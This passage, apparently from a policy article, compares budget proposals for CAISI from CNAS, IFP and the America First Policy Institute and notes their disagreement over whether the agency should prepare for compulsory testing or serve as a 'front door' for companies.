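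Some of the agreement is about a specific request, CAISI's budget, so vagueness doesn't explain all of it. The figures from CNAS and IFP both fall within the America First Policy Institute's range, though the top of that range is twice the bottom. The three groups agree less about what the money is for. CNAS wants officials to plan for compulsory testing, while Mahmood wants CAISI to be a "front door" where companies can ask for help, including with deregulation.
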